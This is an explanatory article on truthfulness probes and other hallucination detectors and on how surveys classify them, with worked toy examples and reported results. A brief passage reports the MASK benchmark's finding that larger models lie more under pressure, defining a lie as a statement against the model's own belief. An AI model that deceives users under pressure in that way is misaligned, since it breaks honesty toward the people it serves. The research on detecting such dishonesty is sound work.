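# How surveys of hallucination detection treat truthfulness probes

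## What is a truthfulness probe, and what is it compared with?

A truthfulness probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activations to predict whether a statement is true or false. The statement may come from a researcher or from the model itself. Researchers build probes because language models produce false claims in fluent, confident prose, and the activations might help detect errors that are not apparent from the text. Surveys of the hallucination detection literature list probes as one of several kinds of detector. Most of the other kinds use only the model's output.

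### Hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds something to it, so that, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes it out,

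state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then draws the next token from those probabilities.

A hidden state is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, and a 70-billion-parameter version with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state. The smaller model therefore produces 384 hidden states for a twelve-token sentence, or about 1.6 million numbers. A typical truthfulness probe takes just one of these vectors as input, usually the one at the last token, because only that position can depend on the whole sentence.

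A good reason to probe the hidden states is that the running sum of updates is the only channel that carries information between the model's components across layers and positions. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states this as a formal proposition. If an early layer computes something about a statement and a later layer uses it, the information has to pass through the hidden states, but not necessarily in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

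### Training a classifier on them

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, names two studies from 2015 as perhaps the first such work on language. They trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical properties and aspects of meaning. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) attached linear classifiers to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers that take readings in many places at once without changing what they measure. Truthfulness probes use the same method, which *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lays out formally. Researchers collect statements labeled true or false, run each one through the language model, and save a chosen layer's hidden state at the last token. They then fit a classifier to predict the labels from the saved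 vectors and test it on statements it has not seen. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, sums the results and adds a constant called the bias. A logistic function can then convert this score into a probability.

Suppose a model's hidden states had two numbers instead of 4,096, and training the probe had produced the weights (1, −1) and a bias of 0, with high scores meaning "false". Here are four new statements with invented hidden states.

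| Statement | Label | Hidden state | Score | Probability of "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 3) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Oslo is in Norway | true | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Rome is in Egypt | false | (4, 1) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Lima is in Japan | false | (2, 1) | 1 | 0.73 |

With a threshold of 0, the probe flags every statement that scores above 0. It catches both false statements but also flags the true one about Oslo, so it gets three out of four right. With a threshold of 1.5, it misses the false statement about Lima and still flags the one about Oslo, so it gets two right.

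Because accuracy depends on the threshold, most studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the detector scores a random false item above a random true one. The table has four pairs of one false and one true item. Rome scores higher than both Paris and Oslo, while Lima scores higher than Paris but not Oslo. Three of the four pairs are ranked correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. AUROC measures only ranking, so adding 10 to every score leaves it at 0.75, although the old threshold of 0 would then flag all four statements.

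The weights also define a direction, (1, −1), and only movement along it changes the score. For example, if a hidden state shifts from (3, 1) to (5, 3), the score is still 2. When true and false statements separate along such a direction, the literature calls it a truth direction.

A classifier might produce such a separation by itself, since even untrained networks can carry usable information. In one of Alain and Bengio's tests on handwritten digits, layers with random weights reduced a probe's error from 8% to 2%. To check for this, Bao and colleagues scrambled the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four with the real weights, so the separation came from the model's training. This doesn't show what the trained model was tracking about those statements, or whether it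 uses the information. Belinkov notes that, in general, a successful probe shows a correlation between hidden states and a property but leaves open whether the model uses that property to produce its output.

### Detectors that work from the output

Output-level methods don't use hidden states. The one that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. If a three-token answer had token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole answer had a probability of 0.36, and a low probability is treated as a sign that the answer may be hallucinated. Because longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, researchers usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach and refinements that give more weight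 to the tokens that carry the answer. The basic weakness is that a model's probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer as well as among different answers. A model can be certain about the capital of France and still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Repeated sampling avoids this problem by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) compute in three steps in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They sample ten answers. They then group answers that logically imply each other, as judged by a second language model. Finally, they calculate the entropy over these clusters, −Σ P(c) ln P(c), where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls in cluster c. Their example is a question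 about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly (KRAS G12C) and sometimes incorrectly (KRAS G12D). If seven of ten answers gave the first and three gave the second, estimating P(c) by counting answers would give an entropy of 0.61. If all ten had the same meaning, the entropy would be 0. Across 30 combinations of task and model, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. The clustering step can make mistakes. When one answer gave 1 October 1998 as the launch date of a television service and another gave only 1998, the method counted them as different meanings and reported a confabulation.

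A third approach is to ask the model. In P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability of the token "True". Verbalised confidence is cruder still, as the model simply states a number from 0 to 100. Kang and colleagues warn that self-checking may inherit the model's biases, and in their own tests the results varied widely with the model and the task. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, verbalised confidence had an AUROC of 0.836 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.759 with LLaMA-3 8B. On school mathematics, its AUROC with LLaMA-3 8B was 0.579, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

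The last family uses evidence from outside the model. A typical system splits a text into single claims, finds a relevant document for each, and tests whether the document implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In principle, this family is best placed to catch an error that the model repeats with full confidence, since the evidence doesn't come from the model. However, its accuracy is limited by the quality of the search. The one search-based checker in Kang and colleagues' experiments scored 0.672 on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3 8B, well below semantic entropy at 0.799.

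### Three levels of access

Which detectors someone can use depends on how much of the model they can access. Black-box methods need only the text, grey-box methods also need token probabilities, and white-box methods need internals such as hidden states or attention weights. Every truthfulness probe is a white-box method. A company can probe its own model, but someone who can use the model only through the company's interface normally can't. This is why the white-box rows for GPT-4o-mini are blank in Kang and colleagues' results.

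The boundaries between these categories are not firm. Semantic entropy is a grey-box method if it weights clusters by token probability, and a black-box one if it only counts answers. Kang and colleagues classify P(True) as black-box, but *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, classifies essentially the same method as grey-box because it reads a token probability.

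More access to a model does not by itself improve detection. On Llama-3.2-3B, Li and colleagues found average AUROCs of 0.661 for black-box detectors, 0.665 for grey-box and 0.659 for white-box. The white-box detectors varied widely, from 0.57 for the weakest to about 0.75 for the strongest. The benchmark splits each dataset into training and test portions, so its trained detectors had the advantage of learning from other examples in the dataset they were tested on.

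### Falsehood, hallucination, lie, uncertainty

These methods all produce a score, but they don't all score the same thing. For example, a model that learned a common mistake in training may answer "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia. The answer is false, but the model is neither unsure nor lying. Another model answers "Canberra" six times in ten and "Sydney" the other four, so it is unsure, though most of its answers are true. A third answers "Canberra" when the question is neutral, but lies and writes "Sydney" when a prompt gives it a reason to mislead tourists. A fourth summarises an article about Australian rainfall and adds that Canberra is the capital, which is true but appears nowhere in the article.

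Studies disagree on whether the fourth case is a hallucination. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) says it is. It studies tasks with a source text and counts any unsupported claim as a hallucination, even when the claim is correct. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for plausible falsehoods, and notes that others define it by a lack of grounding in the training data or the prompt. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to reconcile the definitions by having each study name its reference "world", which can be a source document or the facts at large. This would help, but the field is not yet close to agreement. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counted papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% define hallucination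 as confident incorrectness. It also re-tested 14 methods and found that they mostly respond to expressed uncertainty, which it does not define as hallucination.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and aims to make the receiver accept it. They take the model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. By this definition, a lie can be true if the model's belief is wrong, whereas Bao and colleagues count only untrue statements as lies. *Telling FIBS* (2026) sets aside intent and looks only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60),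 so a test that mixed accuracy with honesty would have shown improvement even though honesty was lower.

Uncertainty is different again, because it describes a spread of possible answers rather than any one of them. Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Repeated sampling is well suited to detecting errors like these, but it can't detect the error of the model that always answers "Sydney". Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect confabulations, their word for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

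A probe is trained to predict labels from a model's hidden states. If the labels mark statements as true or false, the probe learns whatever in the hidden states best predicts those labels. Depending on the statements, that could be truth, the model's confidence, or how familiar a sentence sounds.

### What to look for in a survey

Most readers can't work through this literature on their own, so they rely on surveys to find the relevant methods, group them sensibly, and judge which results hold up. Kang and colleagues' survey is a fair example of the first two tasks. It focuses on question answering, leaves out interactive agents, and classifies 35 methods by basic approach, number of samples, level of access, and whether they need training. Kang and colleagues also ran 16 methods themselves, and one of the best performers on TriviaQA was a probe, with an AUROC of 0.850.

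A probe may fail on data unlike its training set, as CH-Wang and colleagues found when they moved theirs from one task to another. The probed direction may also partly represent what people widely believe rather than what is true, as Bao and colleagues concede about their own probes. A figure like that shows neither problem, so how much a reader should make of it depends on whether surveys discuss them.

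## How do the detectors that surveys list actually work?

Surveys call a detector an internal-state method if it takes its input from a model's hidden states, whatever it was trained to predict. It might predict whether a sentence is true, whether the model would answer differently if asked again, or whether a source document supports a particular word. Most of the designs below date from 2022 to 2024, and researchers tested them on models such as OPT-6.7B and Llama 2. Those models are now far behind the best, so the scores are a poor guide to how a probe would do on a current model.

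### Classifiers trained on true and false sentences

SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) is the simplest of these detectors. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) expected a model's hidden states to carry information about whether a statement is true, because this helps to predict the text that follows. For example, someone who writes "The sun orbits the Earth" may well go on to call it a misconception, while someone who writes "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to move on to the other planets.

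Azaria and Mitchell built a dataset of 6,084 sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They filled in the sentences for the first five topics from tables. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and swapping in the value from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

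The language model reads each sentence, and SAPLMA takes the hidden state h at the last token. A small neural network with layers of 256, 128 and 64 units turns it into one number:

p(true) = logistic(w · f₃(f₂(f₁(h))) + b).

Each f multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero. That last step makes the classifier nonlinear, so it has no single truth direction. A high score means the sentence is true, the reverse of the toy probe in the previous section.

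Azaria and Mitchell trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama 2 7B, where guessing gives 50%. These figures are for the best of the five layers they tried; the last layer gave 64% and 71%. With Llama 2, accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. To check for memorisation, they shuffled the labels and retrained the OPT-6.7B classifier. It then matched the labels of only 62.5% of its training sentences, compared with 86.4% when the labels were real.

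The classifier did worse on text the model had written itself, which is the text a hallucination detector has to classify. On 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7B, accuracy was 64% at best. The classifier labeled about 70% of them true when just under half were, and Azaria and Mitchell suspected that it was labeling anything plausible as true. When they used 30% of the sentences to choose a stricter threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%, so part of the problem was that the original threshold suited the template sentences but not freely written ones.

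### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, replaced the neural network with a subtraction. They averaged the hidden states of the true sentences, averaged those of the false ones, and took the difference:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false), p(true) = logistic(θ · x),

where x is a new sentence's hidden state after subtracting the overall average. Take the four invented statements about Paris, Oslo, Rome and Lima from the previous section. The two true ones average (2, 2) and the two false ones (3, 1), so θ is (−1, 1). This is the same line as the trained probe's (1, −1), pointing the other way, and a high score now means "true".

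To decide which hidden states to use, they ran the model on a true sentence and a false one and swapped hidden states between the runs, one position and layer at a time. The swaps that changed whether the model judged the sentence true included a group at the sentence's final word and the full stop after it, so their probes read the hidden states at the full stop.

Subtraction has an advantage over logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe. Logistic regression finds the weights that best separate the labels. If the training sentences also vary in another feature that overlaps with truth, it tilts the weights to cancel that feature out. The tilt helps on similar sentences, but the weights may then no longer point along the direction in which the model represents truth. When the test sentences come from the same dataset as the training sentences, Marks and Tegmark make a similar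 correction, scoring with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states around their own label's average.

They compared the directions by adding each one to the hidden states of false sentences and asking the model whether the sentences were true. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the model called false sentences true as confidently as it did true ones. With Llama 2 13B and directions computed from sentences about cities, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. With the 70B model, the two scored almost the same (0.58 and 0.55). As a control, they also computed a difference-of-means direction from text that was merely likely or unlikely, with no truth values, and it scored 0.70 on the 13B model. A large effect on the model's answers is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents truth.

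Marks and Tegmark also use "truth" more narrowly than most hallucination research does. They count only simple, uncontroversial factual statements. They exclude answers to questions, so "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value in their sense.

Later work has shown one way a truth direction can arise. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on text where true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false statements alongside other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. With longer training, it learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of later tokens. This is close to what Azaria and Mitchell had guessed in their example about the sun and the Earth.

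All the probes described so far need labeled training sentences. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already tried to find a truth direction without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It has four steps.

1. Write each yes–no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". For "Are cats mammals?" this gives one true text and one false one, and the method doesn't need to know which is which.
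2. Save the hidden state of each text. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
3. Use a linear probe to turn the two hidden states into probabilities of being true, p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text.
4. Adjust the probe's weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over all questions:

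loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would make this term zero, so the loss includes a second term that is small only when the probe gives at least one of the two texts a low probability. Suppose p₊ is 0.9 and p₋ is 0.2. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 for a probe that outputs 0.5 for both texts. To answer the question, CCS averages p₊ and 1 − p₋, which here gives 0.85 for "Yes".

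However, the loss does not distinguish truth from falsehood. A probe that swapped the two values, giving 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", would also have a loss of 0.05. In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, so the evaluation used labels even though the training did not.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. CCS did worst, at 61.7%, on GPT-J, the only one of the five models built like today's chatbots. A prompt full of wrong answers lowered the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Critics have pointed out that other features can satisfy the loss as well as truth does, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing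 of Knowledge* (2024) notes the hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the "Yes"/"No" difference is gone.

Inference-time intervention uses truth directions to change what the model writes. Each layer's attention has many heads that work in parallel. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one linear probe per head on 5,918 question-and-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common human misconceptions. Each probe took its head's output at the last token as input, and a high score meant a truthful answer. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out pairs in LLaMA-7B.

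The intervention then selects the most accurate heads (48 in the main setting) and, at every token the model generates, makes the change

new head output = head output + α · s · θ,

where θ is the head's truth direction, s is how much activations normally vary along it (their standard deviation), and α sets the strength. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, a combined score for truthful and informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. The choice of θ made a difference here as well. On LLaMA-7B the score was 30.5% with no intervention, 34.8% with the probe's own weights as θ, and 42.3% with the difference of means. Pushing harder made the model answer "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but no use to anyone. A survey can fairly list the head probes as detectors, but the headline gain measures better answers, and it would be a mistake to read it as a detection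 score.

### Probes for uncertainty and risk

Semantic entropy, the measure of how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, is expensive because it needs about ten answers per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a probe to predict it from a single hidden state. For each training question they generated one answer and saved a hidden state, then sampled ten more answers and computed the entropy. They split the entropies into "high" and "low" at the point that left the least spread within each group, and fitted

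p(high entropy) = logistic(w · h + b).

Nobody has to check whether any answer is correct. After training, the probe needs only one answer, or none if it reads the last token of the question. A high score means the model would probably give answers with different meanings if asked the same question repeatedly.

Depending on the model and dataset, the probes predicted high or low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. Some of the highest values, on a set of biomedical questions, should count for less, because Kossen and colleagues think the probe did well there largely by recognising yes–no questions, which allow few different answers. A better test added a helpful passage to each trivia question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its average entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores fell too, although its training data had contained no such passages. At detecting wrong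 answers on familiar kinds of question, these probes did about as well as probes trained on correctness, with average AUROC differences of under 3 points in either direction.

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) also read the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, but they trained their classifier on the quality of the answer that followed. Llama 2 7B answered questions from 15 kinds of task, including translation and summarisation, and its answers were graded with three automatic metrics. An answer counted as good if a second model judged that the reference or context implied it and it scored above the median on the other two metrics. It counted as hallucinated if it failed on all three. Answers with mixed results got no label, which presumably left the classifier with the easier cases. Because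 the cutoffs are medians, an answer's label also depends partly on how good the other answers were.

The classifier borrows its form from the feed-forward part of a Llama layer:

H = down(up(x) × SiLU(gate(x))).

Here x is the hidden state, "up", "gate" and "down" are learned linear maps, and SiLU is a smooth function that lets some numbers through and suppresses others. The output estimates how likely the model is to answer the question incorrectly. Average accuracy was 84.3%. Because the probe runs before the model answers, it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. If the question is "What is the capital of Australia?", "Canberra" and "Sydney" get the same score. The probe could still help decide when the model should look something up before answering.

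Ji and colleagues trained a second probe, with the same architecture, to predict whether a question's subject had appeared in the model's training data. They used BBC headlines from 2020 as "seen" and headlines from 2024, after the model's release, as "unseen". The probe was 80% accurate. But a model can easily be wrong about a subject it has seen, so that figure doesn't measure how well the probe detects false answers.

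### Scores that need no truth labels

Three further designs try to avoid labelling altogether. They differ in what takes the labels' place.

INSIDE, by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, has no trained classifier. It samples ten answers to a question and takes the hidden state of each answer's last token from the middle layer. It then computes a 10 × 10 covariance matrix Σ, which records how similar each answer's hidden state is to every other's. The detector's output, the EigenScore, is

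E = (1/K) log det(Σ + αI) = (1/K) Σᵢ log λᵢ,

where K is the number of answers, α is 0.001, I is the identity matrix, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of Σ + αI, which measure how far the answers spread out in independent directions.

An example with two answers shows how the score behaves. If their hidden states are identical, Σ might be a matrix with 1 in all four places. With α added, the eigenvalues are 2.001 and 0.001, and the score is −3.11. If the hidden states have nothing in common, Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, both eigenvalues are 1.001, and the score is about 0. A high EigenScore therefore means that the answers differ. The method is similar to semantic entropy and needs just as many samples, but it compares hidden states instead of using a second model to compare the wording.

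Like semantic entropy, EigenScore struggles with confident errors. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce these errors by clipping extreme activations (the top and bottom 0.2% of values at each position in the vector) while the model generates its answers. They hoped that a less overconfident model would vary its answers more when it is wrong.

HaloScope starts from a pile of answers that nobody has checked. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, assume that most are truthful and that the hallucinated minority have hidden states farther from the average. They subtract the average, use singular value decomposition to find the k directions v₁ to vₖ along which the answers vary most, and give each answer the score

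ζ = (1/k) Σⱼ σⱼ (f · vⱼ)²,

where f is the answer's centred hidden state and σⱼ measures the variation along direction j. Answers above a threshold become provisional hallucinations and the rest provisional truths. A small neural network then learns to tell the two groups apart, and its output is the final score, with high meaning truthful.

ζ does not measure truth directly. With the four toy statements and k = 1, "Paris is in France" has the highest score because its hidden state lies farthest out. The numbers are invented, so this is not evidence against HaloScope, but it shows how much the method depends on its assumption about outliers. That assumption seems to have held well enough on TruthfulQA with Llama 2 7B, where HaloScope's AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained with labels. The EigenScore reached only 0.519 in the same test, perhaps because a model that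 has learned a misconception repeats it consistently.

The claim to need no labels is also slightly overstated. Du and colleagues chose the layer, k and the threshold using a validation set of 100 question–answer pairs, which they had to label as right or wrong. Inference-time intervention, a supervised method, can find its directions with as few as 40 examples.

MIND gets its labels from Wikipedia. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection*, cut an article off just before a randomly chosen name or other entity and had the model continue it. If the continuation began with the original entity, they labelled it correct. If the entity didn't appear in the model's sentence at all, they labelled it a hallucination. A neural network then learned to predict the label from the last token's hidden state in the last layer:

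P(hallucination) = MLP(ReLU(W · h + b)).

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and MLP stands for the remaining layers. With this input, the detector predicted the automatic labels with 71% accuracy on 5,000 new continuations by Llama 2 13B Chat. These labels are easy to produce, but they measure agreement with one article. If the article reads "she moved to Paris" and the model writes "she moved to France", the model's correct statement is labeled "hallucination". A high score therefore means that the model has probably departed from the next passage of the Wikipedia article.

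### Marking errors token by token

Everything so far gives one score to a whole sentence, answer or question. A long answer can mix sound claims with invented ones, so some detectors score each token. CH-Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 13B summarise news, continue conversations using a given fact, and describe restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the shortest stretches that would have to change for the text to match its source, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it. For token i the linear probe is

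pᵢ = logistic(w · hᵢ + b).

A second version replaces hᵢ with a learned weighted average of all the response's hidden states so far. In both versions, a high score means that the source doesn't support this token, whether or not it is factually correct. The labels are somewhat noisy, as the annotators agreed only moderately on which responses contained any hallucination (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.39 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement).

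*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula but defines errors differently. Models wrote long factual answers with many names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The paper counts the last two labels as hallucinated, so a real but obscure person may be wrongly labelled a hallucination.

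Training on such labels has a complication. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, yet every token in the phrase carries the same label. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two losses:

loss = (1 − ω) × (error on each token) + ω × (error on each entity's highest-scoring token).

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the probe learns from every token. As ω rises, training shifts toward the highest token score in each entity, so the probe must score at least one token high in a hallucinated entity and every token low in a supported one. If the four tokens of "born in 2002" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8, the entity scores 0.8.

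On Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained inside the model along with the probe, raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90, but this version is no longer a pure probe because it alters the model it reads. The labels are imperfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities, and when the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), among others, reuses the annotations, and it compares linear and nonlinear probes on a smaller Qwen model.

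### The same text under different detectors

The Australian examples from the previous section show how far apart these targets are. Suppose that each detector predicted its own target perfectly.

| Detector | Model always answers "Sydney" | Unsure model happens to answer "Canberra" | Summary adds, correctly but without support, that Canberra is the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | flags it | passes it | passes it |
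| Semantic entropy probe, EigenScore | passes it | flags it | depends on whether other samples add it too |
| CH-Wang and colleagues' token probe | has no source to check | has no source to check | flags it |
| Obeso and colleagues' entity probe | flags it | passes it | passes it |

SAPLMA and the semantic entropy probe give opposite results on both of the first two answers. Both are working as intended, so better training wouldn't remove the disagreement. When a survey ranks such detectors by AUROC on a single dataset, the ranking depends partly on how many of the dataset's errors are confident and how many are guesses.

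Detectors with the same name can be trained to predict different things. Li and colleagues needed a version of MIND for the OpenHalDet benchmark that would work beyond Wikipedia, so they trained its classifier on answers labelled correct or hallucinated. They also gave it a second input, the average hidden state over the whole answer. This version is still called MIND, but it is a supervised classifier of correctness, much closer to SAPLMA than to the original MIND.

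## Where do surveys place probes among other detection methods?

Surveys of hallucination detection don't share a scheme for classifying detectors, so different surveys can put a probe under different headings or leave it out. Alansari and Luqman (2025) compared their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, with eleven earlier ones. They marked four of the eleven as proposing a new classification of detection methods, and their own survey added a fifth.

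The surveys agree more on how to classify hallucinations. Alansari and Luqman use a division from *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, which Lei Huang and colleagues first released in 2023, and so do Kang and colleagues. It separates factuality hallucinations, which contradict real-world facts or make up new ones, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the answer's own logic.

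Detectors are hard to sort because they can reasonably be grouped by what they read, what their score is supposed to measure, whether they need training, or which stage of a model's development caused the error. SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell's classifier of true and false sentences, shows how much the choice matters. It came out in 2023, early enough to be included in every survey below.

### What gets a probe into a survey

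To make their survey as widely applicable as possible, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, concentrate on methods that work while the model is answering and need neither additional data nor changes to the model. Supervised probes don't change the model, but they need labelled statements, so they don't meet the condition on additional data, and SAPLMA is missing from the survey's account of the methods. The same condition would also exclude HaloScope and MIND, which train without truth labels but still need text to learn from.

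This rule is sensible for readers who want a method they can use immediately. But it appears in only one sentence of the introduction, and a reader who misses it could easily conclude that researchers use hidden states only for scores that need no training.

Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe a more formal selection process. They searched four academic databases for work from 2020 to 2025 and found 157 candidates. Screening titles and abstracts left 112. They then removed 7 duplicates, 5 papers because of their language, and 58 because they couldn't get the full text. They read the remaining 42 and kept 30. They lost more papers to missing full texts than to both rounds of relevance screening combined (45 and 12). The survey cites more than 100 works overall, including SAPLMA, so the 30 are only a core.

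The search terms may matter as much as the screening. Lamba and colleagues give examples such as "LLM hallucination", "factual inconsistency in generative models" and "reliability of large language models". Much of the work on probes uses other words, such as truth, lying and latent knowledge. A title search for the survey's terms would miss *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (the SAPLMA paper) and *The Geometry of Truth*. Lamba and colleagues also checked the reference lists of highly cited articles, which may be how SAPLMA was included.

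Alansari and Luqman's survey has the broadest scope. They define detection as identifying output that is inaccurate, nonsensical or inconsistent with the input or context, and they discuss many detectors that read hidden states. But of the probes described in the previous section, their 271 references include only MIND. They therefore cover recent designs but omit the simpler ones that came first, such as SAPLMA. They report that a newer detector, PRISM, outperformed earlier detectors based on internal states, but they don't name those earlier detectors.

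Kang and colleagues treat hallucination detection as a use for uncertainty scores, in which a detector flags every answer whose uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold. Their survey includes probes, such as SAPLMA, whose output can be used as this kind of score.

| Survey | Date | Heading for hidden-state detectors | Hidden-state detectors named there | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | October 2025 | Internal state examination | SAPLMA, semantic entropy probes, HaloScope, INSIDE, Factoscope, Feature-Gaps, Mahalanobis distance | Uncertainty methods for question answering |
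| Alansari and Luqman | 2025, updated 2026 | Split between uncertainty and learning, with some also marked as embedding | MIND, PRISM, HaluGNN, TSV, HaluNet, HalluShift | Any method for finding inaccurate, nonsensical or inconsistent output |
| Xia and colleagues | 2025 | Latent information | INSIDE, a covariance score by Sriramanan and colleagues | Mainly methods that need no additional data and no changes to the model |
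| Lamba and colleagues | 2026 | Model internal state analysis, under training-related detection | SAPLMA | Work on hallucination, factual inconsistency or reliability, 2020–2025 |

### A class for everything inside the model

The simplest way to place a probe is by its input. Kang and colleagues divide detectors into those that use token probabilities, those that compare several outputs, those that ask the model to check itself, and those that examine the model's internal state, as probes do. The last class contains 13 of the 35 methods they classify. They justify using hidden states on the grounds that hallucinated and factual answers occupy different regions of the hidden-state space.

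Only seven of the 13 use hidden states or similar activations. The other six use attention weights, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones. Lookback Lens, for instance, compares a model's attention to the supplied text with its attention to the words it has generated. Readers can therefore infer from the class that a detector needs white-box access, but little about what its score means or how well it works.

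Kang and colleagues tested three methods from this class on TriviaQA with LLaMA-3 8B. SAPLMA came second of 16 methods, with an AUROC of 0.850. INSIDE came twelfth with 0.711, and a score based on attention came last with 0.523, barely above chance. LARS came first, but it belongs to a different class because it is a trained model that reads the question, the answer and the token probabilities. LARS and SAPLMA also led on school mathematics, with 0.834 and 0.815. Kang and colleagues attribute the two methods' lead to their training on labelled data.

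On those two datasets, whether a method was trained predicted its score better than where its input came from. That didn't hold for biographies, where one answer contains many separate claims. LARS fell to eighth place and SAPLMA to thirteenth, out of 15 methods.

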